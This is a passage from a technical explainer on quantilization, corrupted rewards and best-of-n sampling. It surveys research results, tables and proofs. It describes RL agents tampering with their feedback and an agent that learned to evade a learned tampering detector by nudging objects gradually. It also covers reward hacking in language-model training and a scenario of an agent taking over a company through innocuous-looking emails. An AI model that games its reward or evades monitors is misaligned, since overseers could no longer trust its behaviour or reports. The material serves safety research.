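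No method can improve on that rate in general. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves this with an argument similar to the mirror argument, using two processes that produce identical observed rewards but have true values that differ by order √p. Trimming extreme readings would not help the robot in the shower, because every reading it takes there is 1.

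### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues escape the no-free-lunch result by assuming the following.

1. At most m states are corrupt. (The designers may also know that certain states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab.)
2. The agent can move freely. It can get from any state to any other, and it can stay where it is.
3. Many states pay well. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them must therefore pay 0.5 or more, and at least a fifth must pay 0.8 or more.

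They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but this fails in both the boat and shower examples, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is roughly zero. They concede that the second assumption rarely holds outside toy problems, but think some weaker form of the third is often realistic, because there are usually many ways to earn reward.

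Even with all three assumptions, a maximiser can fail almost completely. More surprisingly, an agent that treats the readings only as evidence and maximises expected true reward can fail just as badly. Once this agent has visited every state, it can learn nothing more about which readings are false, and its prior beliefs lead it to settle on one state. With only two corrupt states, the same readings could come from a process in which that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looks poor has a true reward of 1. For both agents, the long-run regret per step can reach 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states that might be corrupt, so it is 0.999 with a thousand states.

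### Sampling among well-paying states

The quantilizing agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. The base distribution γ is uniform over states, and the designer sets a reward threshold instead of fixing q directly. Because γ is not based on human behaviour, the method is safe only if corrupt states are a small fraction of all states.

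Suppose any state might be corrupt. By the third assumption, at least (1 − δ)|S| states truly pay δ or more. If they are all on the list, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most m/((1 − δ)|S|). Corruption could also keep a good state off the list by lowering its reading, but each corrupt state used in this way leaves one fewer to put on the list, so the limit still holds. In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing, while every sound state on the list is worth at least δ. Hence

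average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher δ makes the sound states on the list better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − (m/|S|)/(1 − δ)², which is zero when

δ = 1 − √(m/|S|).

At this threshold the average true reward is at least (1 − √(m/|S|))². No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))².

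| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The regret limit is an average over the possible outcomes of the agent's single draw. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent keeps about 3.2% of all states, so by the ε/q rule it has up to a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt one. It would then stay there permanently and might earn nothing, while in the other runs, about 97 in 100, it would earn at least 0.968 per step.

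Everitt and colleagues compare quantilizing to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. Programmers often shuffle the list first so that nobody can deliberately supply one that is slow to sort. Shuffling doesn't help if the list is already in random order, and quantilizing wouldn't help if states were corrupted at random.

### Why random actions and random policies don't work

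Many reinforcement-learning agents already act partly at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but at a fixed rate ε it takes a random one (this ε is unrelated to the bad share). A softmax agent can choose any action but is more likely to choose those with higher estimated values.

Neither agent has a comparable guarantee. Suppose there are two states and 100 actions. One action leads to a sound state with a reward just under 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both agents rate those 99 actions slightly higher, and even a random choice leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, so their regret is close to 1. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states with equal probability, however many actions lead to each, so its regret is about one half.

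Staying in one state is rarely a good way to earn reward in practice, so the agent needs to choose among policies. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies has the same problem as sampling actions. If one corrupt state gives very high reward and many routes lead into and out of it, most of the top policies may differ only in how they reach it.

The remedy in the 2017 paper is to ensure that the candidate policies earn their rewards in different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the observed reward. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ divided by the number of states in it. For example, suppose a policy loops through four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. Each state with a reward of 1 contributes 1/4, so those two states support the policy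 at δ = 0.5.

The agent looks for non-overlapping supporting sets that together cover as many states as possible. It picks one of the covered states at random and follows the policy which that state's set supports. Because the sets don't overlap, a corrupt state can support only one policy. If the sets cover N states, the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − m/N).

This limit can be very weak. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 at each drop-off and nothing during the nine steps in between. Its average reward is 0.1, so δ can't be higher than 0.1 and the limit on regret can't be lower than 0.9. Part of that 0.9 is an artefact of comparing the robot with an imaginary agent that earns 1 at every step.

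The method is also impractical, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent has to evaluate every fixed policy. With five actions available in each of 25 states, there are about 300 quadrillion such policies. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, later developed a policy-level version that starts from a reference policy instead.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, with the standard deviation over 100 runs.

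| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.0085 ± 0.00004 | 0.031 ± 0.005 | 0.0092 ± 0.0001 |
| Q-learning (softmax) | 0.035 ± 0.00006 | 0.074 ± 0.0005 | 0.111 ± 0.0006 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

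Ordinary Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile in almost every run. The quantilizing agent did better on average in every setting, but its results varied widely because each run depended on one draw. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, the mean and spread are consistent with about 85 runs ending on a goal tile and 15 on the corrupt one.

With one corrupt tile in 25, the recommended δ is 0.8, and the theory guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.64. The agent fell far short of this with one goal tile. The grid violates the third assumption, which requires at least five tiles with a reward of 0.8 or more. The grid has at most four.

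That doesn't fully explain the result. The observed rewards on the grid are 0.1, 0.9 and 1, so all three thresholds keep the same tiles: the goals and the corrupt one. By the paper's definition, an agent with one goal tile should end up on it half the time and average about 0.45, whatever the threshold. It averaged 0.133 at δ = 0.5 and 0.049 at δ = 0.8, which is much too low to be chance over 100 runs. The agent in the experiment probably didn't follow the definition exactly. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to the 0.6 and 0.72 that the definition implies.

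The shorter conference version by Everitt and colleagues reports only the results for four goal tiles and says that different thresholds perform similarly. It omits how badly the recommended threshold did when good tiles were scarce.

Q-learning failed here because the corrupt tile had the highest observed reward. Learners can fail in the same way even when tampering yields less reward than the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three "needs" that built up over time, and it earned extra reward for relieving them. In some runs, it had an action that simply reset its needs to zero.

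The extra reward could never total more than 0.75 per episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that. But agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs when they could reset their needs, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for agents to learn the task every time. A quantilizer would also be vulnerable to this problem, since it can only sample from good options it has already found.

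### Checking a reward from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other reading to check a corrupt one against. Everitt and colleagues suggest "decoupled" feedback, which also lets the agent learn about the rewards of states it isn't in. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. Whether the information is corrupt then depends on where the agent is when it receives it.

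Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt. If the agent observes in each state that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, it can be sure these values are right, because if either were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. An ordinary agent gets the same two numbers but observes each state's value only in that state, so it can't rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

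The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. In the second case it takes a majority vote. If two states are corrupt and the agent observes from five, at least three readings will be correct. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in the lab could meet the first condition, and that stories could meet the second because they can describe almost any situation. An agent that learns by watching a person act is a borderline case, because it mostly learns about states near its current one.

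*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. If the first action tampers with the feedback, it raises the rating of the second, which is usually a different action. On average, all actions benefit equally from the tampering, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer it.

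In one experiment, an agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D room. It received feedback through pairs of blocks whose distance apart encoded a number, so it could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
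| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on rewards it couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from using approval at all. The supervisor's rating already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to look one step ahead and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to 6–12%. The rate was 6% even for the agent that gained nothing by tampering, so some of the tampering was probably accidental.

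The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an agent that bribes the supervisor to approve of one particular action. The supervisor in the experiment was also unusually good, since it was a neural network trained on the true rewards.

Majority voting fails if most sources share an error. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns from several evaluators, most of whom may be flatterers. They prove that if the biased majority favours the wrong action, an agent that learns efficiently from the average rating keeps losing true reward at a constant rate. They propose that the agent occasionally check the evaluators against facts or safety rules it can verify for itself. After each check, the agent reduces each evaluator's weight according to how far off they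 were.

These spot-checks do the same job as safe states. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the method can recover the right behaviour even if 80% of evaluators are adversarial, provided the honest evaluators agree with the checks more closely than the others do. An evaluator that told the truth about everything the agent could check and lied about the rest would therefore keep its influence.

Developers of language models can cross-check a training reward by having other models grade the same answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The training judge and the panel use the same list of criteria, so a gap between their scores exposes mistakes by the judge but can't reveal a criterion missing from the list.

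### Detecting corrupt states

An agent with no second source of information about rewards might still recognise a corrupt state if its reward differs sharply from those of nearby states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them, which the designer defines. If the observed rewards of two states differ by more than that distance, at least one of the states must be corrupt.

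The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes the worst first until no violations remain. It finds exactly the corrupt states if each of them breaks the rule more badly than any sound state does. The agent then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward consistent with its sound neighbours.

Mancuso and colleagues tried this on two small grids where the true reward rose by one point per tile towards the goal and a few corrupt tiles showed a reward of 11 instead of 6. An ordinary agent headed for the corrupt tiles and earned a true reward of 48. With the detector it earned 64, the best possible, but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. This is better than quantilizing could do, since it leaves no regret, but it depends entirely on the distance. The agent would discard a real but isolated high reward as a spike, and someone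 manipulating the rewards could avoid detection by gradually raising those of a whole neighbourhood.

Uesato and colleagues found that a learned detector can stop working once an agent trains against it. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every case when they tested it on a separate agent. They then used the network to penalise an agent during training and to end any episode in which it detected tampering with fairly high confidence. The agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

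Detection is also unreliable for language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares systems that estimate when reward hacking began in six training runs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often detected the hacking but dated its start much too early or too late. Simpler fixed monitors missed it in three of the six runs, and in the runs where they detected it, access to the proxy score didn't make their dates more accurate.

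## Many decisions in a row

The limit of 1/q on a quantilizer's expected cost covers a single draw from the base distribution γ. Most agents make many decisions, so the designer must choose what counts as one draw. A trading agent could quantilize each trade separately or quantilize a plan for the whole year. The two approaches can allow very different amounts of harm with the same q.

### Two games

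Taylor's example uses two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1, and that number is its score. γ is uniform, and q is 12.5%.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Under γ, both numbers are that high only one time in 64. An agent that quantilizes the games jointly ranks pairs by their total and keeps the top eighth, which are the pairs that total at least 1.5.

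Now suppose that only pairs with both numbers above 0.875 do hidden harm. The separate agent always picks such a pair, so its expected harm is 64 times that of imitation. The joint agent picks such a pair an eighth of the time, so its expected harm is eight times that of imitation, which is the single-draw limit.

| Rule | Largest probability ratio for a pair | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
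| Imitation | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, q = 0.354 | 8 | 1.646 |
| Joint, q = 1/8 | 8 | 1.667 |
| Separate, q = 1/8 | 64 | 1.875 |
| Joint, q = 1/64 | 64 | 1.882 |

At q = 1/8 the separate agent scores higher than the joint one, but only because it departs further from γ. A joint agent that departs equally far scores slightly higher still. With only two games the difference is small, so a designer who prefers separate choices can raise q to 0.354 and lose very little score.

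### A hundred steps

Over T separate choices, the probability ratio of a whole sequence can reach (1/q)ᵀ. At q = 0.1, ten steps are enough for a factor of ten billion. To keep the total factor at F, the designer has to set

q = F^(−1/T)

at each step. For a factor of 100 over 100 steps, q is about 0.955, so the agent can discard only the worst 4.5% of ordinary behaviour each time.

That leaves little room for improvement. Over a hundred number-naming games, imitation averages a total of 50, and an agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.955 averages about 52. An agent that quantilizes all hundred games jointly with q = 0.01 has the same limit of 100 and averages about 58. The first agent does worse because it rules out every sequence that contains a very low number, including many with high totals.

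Joint quantilization is harder to carry out. At q = 0.01, an agent that works by sampling has to draw and score about 100 complete plans for each one it keeps. This is feasible for a paragraph of text but not for a year of trading, unless the agent has a good simulator. Each plan also has to end somewhere, and the factors of successive plans multiply. An agent that quantilizes each year's plan at q = 0.1 has a total factor of 100 after two years and 1,000 after three.

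### When costs add up

The factor (1/q)ᵀ is a worst case, in which the harm depends on a particular combination of choices. If each step does its own harm, whatever happens at the others, the total expected harm is the sum of the expected harms from each step. Quantilizing each step separately multiplies each of these by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the total by at most 1/q, however many steps there are.

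In the two games, suppose each number above 0.875 does one unit of harm. Imitation then does 0.25 units of harm on average and the separate agent does 2, which is eight times as much instead of 64. The absolute risk still grows with the number of decisions. If one in 100,000 of an imitator's actions is bad, the imitator has about a 1% chance of doing something bad in 1,000 decisions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance.

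This argument also holds only if the steps are independent, as the two games are. In most tasks, one choice determines which situation the agent faces next. If a market crash takes ten unusual steps in a row, an agent with q = 0.5 could double the probability of each and cause crashes 1,024 times as often as people do.

### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor's counterexample to additive costs is a trading agent that buys or sells one Google share every minute, each with a probability of 50% under γ. Elsewhere, a computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program.

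Suppose the agent's trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI. People make each of these trades half the time, but they would produce that exact sequence with a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000. A designer who assumed additive costs would miss this and conclude that the agent is at most twice as costly as people.

Taylor notes that separate quantilization would not lead to this outcome. But an agent that did produce the program would pass a safety test based on additive costs.

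Deliberate manipulation makes the example more worrying. With two equally likely actions and q = 0.5, a quantilizer always takes the one with the higher score. Anyone who could decide each minute which trade scored higher could therefore dictate the program bit by bit. At q = 0.9, the agent would choose the higher-scoring trade only 56% of the time, so the file would be mostly noise. If the agent quantilized all million trades jointly at q = 0.5, the program would be at most twice as likely as under γ, so it would still be practically impossible.

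Taylor's intuition was that separate quantilization is usually not dangerous, and the post left open whether some condition on costs could permit it while excluding the program. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* is more worried. They consider quantilization safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but think that repeatedly quantilizing short steps might produce an unaligned agent that pursues its own ends through human-like actions. For example, each email it sends might be one an ordinary manager could have sent, while the emails together give it control of a company.

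The commenter adds that one of Kosoy's designs for learning agents avoids the problem of repeated steps. There, the user reports how likely eventual success seems, and the agent can use that report to quantilize its short-term behaviour relative to the user's own policy.

### Tokens, replies and tasks

A designer who quantilizes a language model can treat a token, a whole reply or a whole task as the action. *From r to Q* (2024) describes the first two. In the token-level version, the state is all the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to that text to form the new state. In the reply-level version, the model makes a single decision, the entire reply.

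If a model quantilizes each token of a 256-token reply at q = 0.9, some replies could become about 500 billion times more likely than under the base distribution γ. Limiting that factor to ten would require a q of about 0.991 per token, which is almost pure imitation of γ. Quantilizing whole replies at q = 0.1 also limits the factor to ten, and it selects far more effectively.

Additive costs don't help at the level of tokens. Instructions for making a poison are harmful because of how the words combine, and hardly any single word is harmful on its own. The score has a similar problem, since developers usually train it on people's preferences between complete replies.

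The assumption that harms are additive is more plausible for separate replies, since a rude answer to one customer does the same harm whatever the model tells the next. But an agent that makes 50 edits to a program, each quantilized at q = 0.1, could make some combinations of edits 10⁵⁰ times more likely. A backdoor can consist of several edits that each look routine, so quantilizing over the whole task is safer for this kind of work.

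### Choosing a plan one step at a time

An agent can quantilize a whole plan without writing it out in advance. In the two games, the joint agent could name its first number and then choose the second based on it. It would need at least 0.9 after a 0.6, but only 0.55 or more after a 0.95. To reproduce the joint distribution, it must also choose the first number with the right probabilities, favouring numbers that make a total of at least 1.5 more likely.

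*Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project proposal for the AI Safety Camp research programme, builds on this. The agent aims for a total reward of at least β. In each situation, it multiplies the reference policy's probability of each action by the chance that the reference policy would reach β after that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the environment contains no randomness, the agent's complete runs follow the same distribution as the reference policy's runs that reach β. The share of the reference policy's runs that reach β is q.

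Kolb proposes approximating this by adapting soft Q-learning, an existing training method that starts from a reference policy. The main change is to cap the total reward smoothly at about β, so that the agent gains almost nothing by going beyond it. The agent also has to track how much reward it has collected, because that determines how much it still needs.

The method fails in random environments. Suppose β is 5, an ordinary trade pays 1 and a lottery ticket pays 10 one time in a thousand. If the agent can make only one purchase, every past run that reached 5 included a winning ticket, so the agent would always buy a ticket and lose 999 times in 1,000. Kolb notes that the rule can also make an agent too cautious, depending on the situation. Soft Q-learning already includes a correction for excessive risk-taking, but Kolb thinks the capped version would ideally have further adjustments.

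Taylor's original rule avoids the difficulty because it ranks policies by their expected score, before the outcomes of chance events are known. Kolb thinks this version can't feasibly be broken down into separate choices. Kosoy found a way to do something similar when the hidden costs have a suitable structure.

### Kosoy's quantilal policies

Kosoy's setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The designer knows the rewards, the transition probabilities between states, and a reference policy, such as how people behave. Each state may also carry a hidden, nonnegative penalty, and the designer knows only that this penalty averages at most η per step under the reference policy.

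Let v(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and v₀(s) the share under the reference policy. As in Taylor's game for a single decision, the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty where the ratio is largest, which here means the state with the largest v(s)/v₀(s). The agent's guaranteed true utility is therefore

average reward − η × largest v(s)/v₀(s).

Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it maximises this quantity. Because the ratio compares how often the agent ends up in each state, the guarantee also covers a series of small steps that together lead to an unusual state.

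The agent doesn't need to remember its past to follow a quantilal policy. The guarantee depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state. Take any policy, however complicated, and record how often it takes each action in each state. A simpler policy that always uses those frequencies spends the same share of time in every state, so its guarantee is the same. (Kosoy proves this for the usual case in which each step counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before.)

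### A trader with three states

In this example, a trader is either at the desk, in a routine trade or in a leveraged trade, which uses borrowed money. At the desk, the trader can wait or start either kind of trade, and the trader returns to the desk one step after starting a trade. The reward is 0 at the desk, 4 in a routine trade and 10 in a leveraged trade. At each step at the desk, people have a 75% chance of waiting, a 20% chance of starting a routine trade and a 5% chance of starting a leveraged trade.

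The table gives long-run averages for η = 0.5.

| Policy | Desk | Routine | Leveraged | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (people) | 80% | 16% | 4% | 1.04 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Always start a routine trade | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 3.125 | 0.44 |
| Always start a leveraged trade | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | −1.25 |
| Quantilal | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.35 |

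The quantilal policy never waits. At the desk, it starts a routine trade with probability 0.8 and a leveraged one with probability 0.2, the same proportion as people do. Always waiting would earn nothing, so every policy that takes a fixed action at the desk has a worse guarantee than this one. Randomising raises the guarantee by nearly a full point, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser never needs to randomise in a process like this.

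At the desk, the policy is four times as likely to make each kind of trade on a given step, but it is at the desk less often, so it spends only 2.5 times as much time in each. A limit on actions would have overstated the risk here, although it understated the risk in the ten-step crash.

The same policy is best for any η between 0.24 and 1.04. Below 0.24, the best policy starts a leveraged trade every time. Above 1.04, even the reference policy has a negative guarantee.

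This example also shows why a quantilal policy isn't always "the top fraction" of ordinary behaviour. If the designer allows a ratio of ten, the best tenth of people's time is 40% leveraged trades and 60% routine ones, with no time at the desk. No policy can achieve this, because every trade leads back to the desk. The best policy within the same limit spends 50% of its time at the desk, 40% in leveraged trades and 10% in routine ones.

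### Computing the policy

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, turns the problem into a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the guarantee V and, for each state and action, the share of time the agent spends in that state taking that action. The program makes V as large as possible under these constraints:

- The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
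- The time spent in each state matches the time that flows into it, given the starting point and the transition probabilities.
- The agent spends no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
- For each state s that the reference policy does visit, V is at most the average reward minus η × v(s)/v₀(s).

The last constraint applies to every state, so V can't exceed the guarantee against the adversary's best choice. To recover the policy, the designer divides the time spent on each action in a state by the total time spent in that state.

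Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation here. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions on each gives a program with only 126 unknowns, whereas the supporting-set method of Everitt and colleagues has to evaluate every fixed policy.

The guarantee assumes that penalties attach to single states and add up over time. Taylor's trading program violates this assumption if the state contains only the current price. Including the full record of trades in the state could fix this, because the file that spells out the program would then be a state that people almost never reach. But after a million trades there would be 2^1,000,000 possible records, and an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states could not finish in any practical amount of time. Kosoy's result also requires a known environment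 and leaves continuous or partly hidden states to future work.

### Agents that have to learn

A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without the transition probabilities that the linear program needs. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty against flawed proxies is a practical method similar to Kosoy's rule, because it can limit how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The agent learns by trial and error while a second network learns to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's. The penalty depends on the average squared ratio of the agent's visit frequencies to the base policy's, instead of the largest ratio.

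A glucose simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues shows why it matters which states an agent visits. The agent controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. The agent can stay close to the base policy by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on step-by-step action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

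They compared the two kinds of penalty in four simulations with many steps. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
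| Penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits did better every time, and the difference was largest for glucose, where an agent trained on the true reward scored −43.4. The comparison overstates how well both methods would work in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same, since the reply is one decision. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use.

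*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is closer to Kosoy's game because the agent trains against a worst-case reward. The paper reports that this training gives better worst-case performance and more stable results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

Limiting visits works badly when good behaviour is also unusual. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid environments in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy that exploited the flawed reward.

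In the game Rocks and Diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10, while the reward for diamonds is 1. No strength worked in any of ten runs of this game. In the other three games, the share of runs in which some strength worked ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the game, the measure of distance and how much the policies randomised.

This can happen if, for example, the good policy earns 2 more than the reference at a distance of 1, and the exploiting policy earns 12 more than the reference at a distance of 2. The penalty per unit of distance must then be below 2 for the good policy to beat the reference, but above 10 for it to beat the exploiting policy. Opryshko and colleagues compared only three policies per run, so some other policy might still have improved safely on the reference. A limit on the largest ratio would fail in the same way if the good policy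 needed a higher limit than the exploiting one.

Some environments also contain traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually fall into one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor, and proves a limit on regret without assuming that the environment is free of traps or regularly resets.

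Kosoy had planned to combine this with quantilal policies by using the advisor's behaviour as the reference policy, which the agent would learn over time. The advisor would no longer have to meet the original framework's condition of sound judgement, but the agent's regret would be measured against the best quantilal guarantee instead of the best possible reward. The bound on regret would also include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps.

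## Best-of-n sampling in language models

Developers of language models already use a method close to quantilization, called best-of-n sampling. It draws n complete replies to the same prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. This score is the proxy, and the language model supplies the base distribution γ.

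Best-of-n returns only replies that the model has produced, so its output is always in the support of γ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces the exploit and on the number of draws.

### A limit of n

Best-of-n can return a reply y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability γ(y), so

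probability of returning y ≤ nγ(y).

No reply becomes more than n times likelier, which is the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Now suppose that bad replies have a total share ε and always get the top scores. Best-of-n then returns a bad reply whenever it draws one. All n draws are harmless with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

risk = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1% and n = 100, the risk is 9.5%. This is just under the 10% limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, because a batch with two bad draws still produces only one bad reply.

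Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n can both make a reply at most n times as likely as it is under γ, but best-of-n approaches that limit only for the highest-scoring replies. Suppose each reply has a rank equal to the share of γ that scores below it, and that there are no ties. Best-of-n returns a reply ranked below u only if all n draws rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating shows that a reply at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under γ. For n = 10, this ratio is 10 at the top, 3.9 at rank 0.9 and 0.02 at rank 0.5, the median. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero everywhere else.

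| Rule | Largest ratio | Average rank | Chance of a reply from below the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 0.95 | 14% |

The average rank is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − q/2 for a quantilizer, so best-of-n needs n = 19 to match q = 0.1, which raises the largest ratio from 10 to 19. In the earlier example with uniform scores and an average hidden cost of 0.005, the best quantilizer guaranteed a true utility of 0.9. Best-of-n guarantees at most about 0.86, at n = 13.

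Best-of-n does better than a quantilizer if the designer measures the average departure from γ. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for n = 10. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q of about 0.25 and a lower average rank, 0.88. But the worst-case comparison matters more here, because a rare disaster can be among the outputs whose probability increases most relative to γ.

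### A quantilizer from a finite sample

A developer can turn best-of-n into the sampling version of a quantilizer by keeping the top-scoring qN of the N replies drawn and returning one of them at random. This only approximates sampling from the true top q fraction of γ, but the limit of 1/q still holds exactly, however small the sample.

This limit holds because the rule returns any one of the N draws with probability at most 1/(qN), whatever the scores are. On average, Nγ(y) of the draws are the reply y, so the probability of returning y is at most Nγ(y) × 1/(qN) = γ(y)/q. If qN isn't a whole number, rounding it up preserves the limit because it lowers each kept reply's chance of being returned.

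A small sample makes the selection less precise. For q = 0.1 the figures are as follows.

| Replies drawn | Replies kept | Average rank | Chance of a reply from below the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 35% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.929 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.946 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.950 | 4% |

The first row is best-of-10, so best-of-n is the version of this quantilizer that needs the least computation. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 takes ten times as much computation for generating and scoring, and raises the average rank by less than 0.04. Best-of-n needs the same kind of extra computation that *Quantilizers and Generative Models* counts against quantilizers, yet it remains popular.

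Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the same rule by maximising the expected score minus a penalty that applies only where a reply's probability ratio exceeds a chosen number M. The solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base distribution. They approximate this by drawing N replies and picking at random from the top N/M, rounded up. They prove that the average rank is at least 1 − 1/(2M) − 1/N.

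They also state that the rule's output differs from the ideal quantilizer's by at most 1/N in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. This can't be right, because with N = M = 10 the rule picks an output outside the true top tenth 35% of the time, and the ideal quantilizer never does. The error doesn't affect their main theorem, which needs only the result about average rank.

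The finite-sample quantilizer lets the developer set the computing budget and the risk separately, whereas raising n in best-of-n raises both. A larger N makes the quantilizer's selection more precise while the largest ratio stays at M, and Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee that doesn't get worse as N grows.

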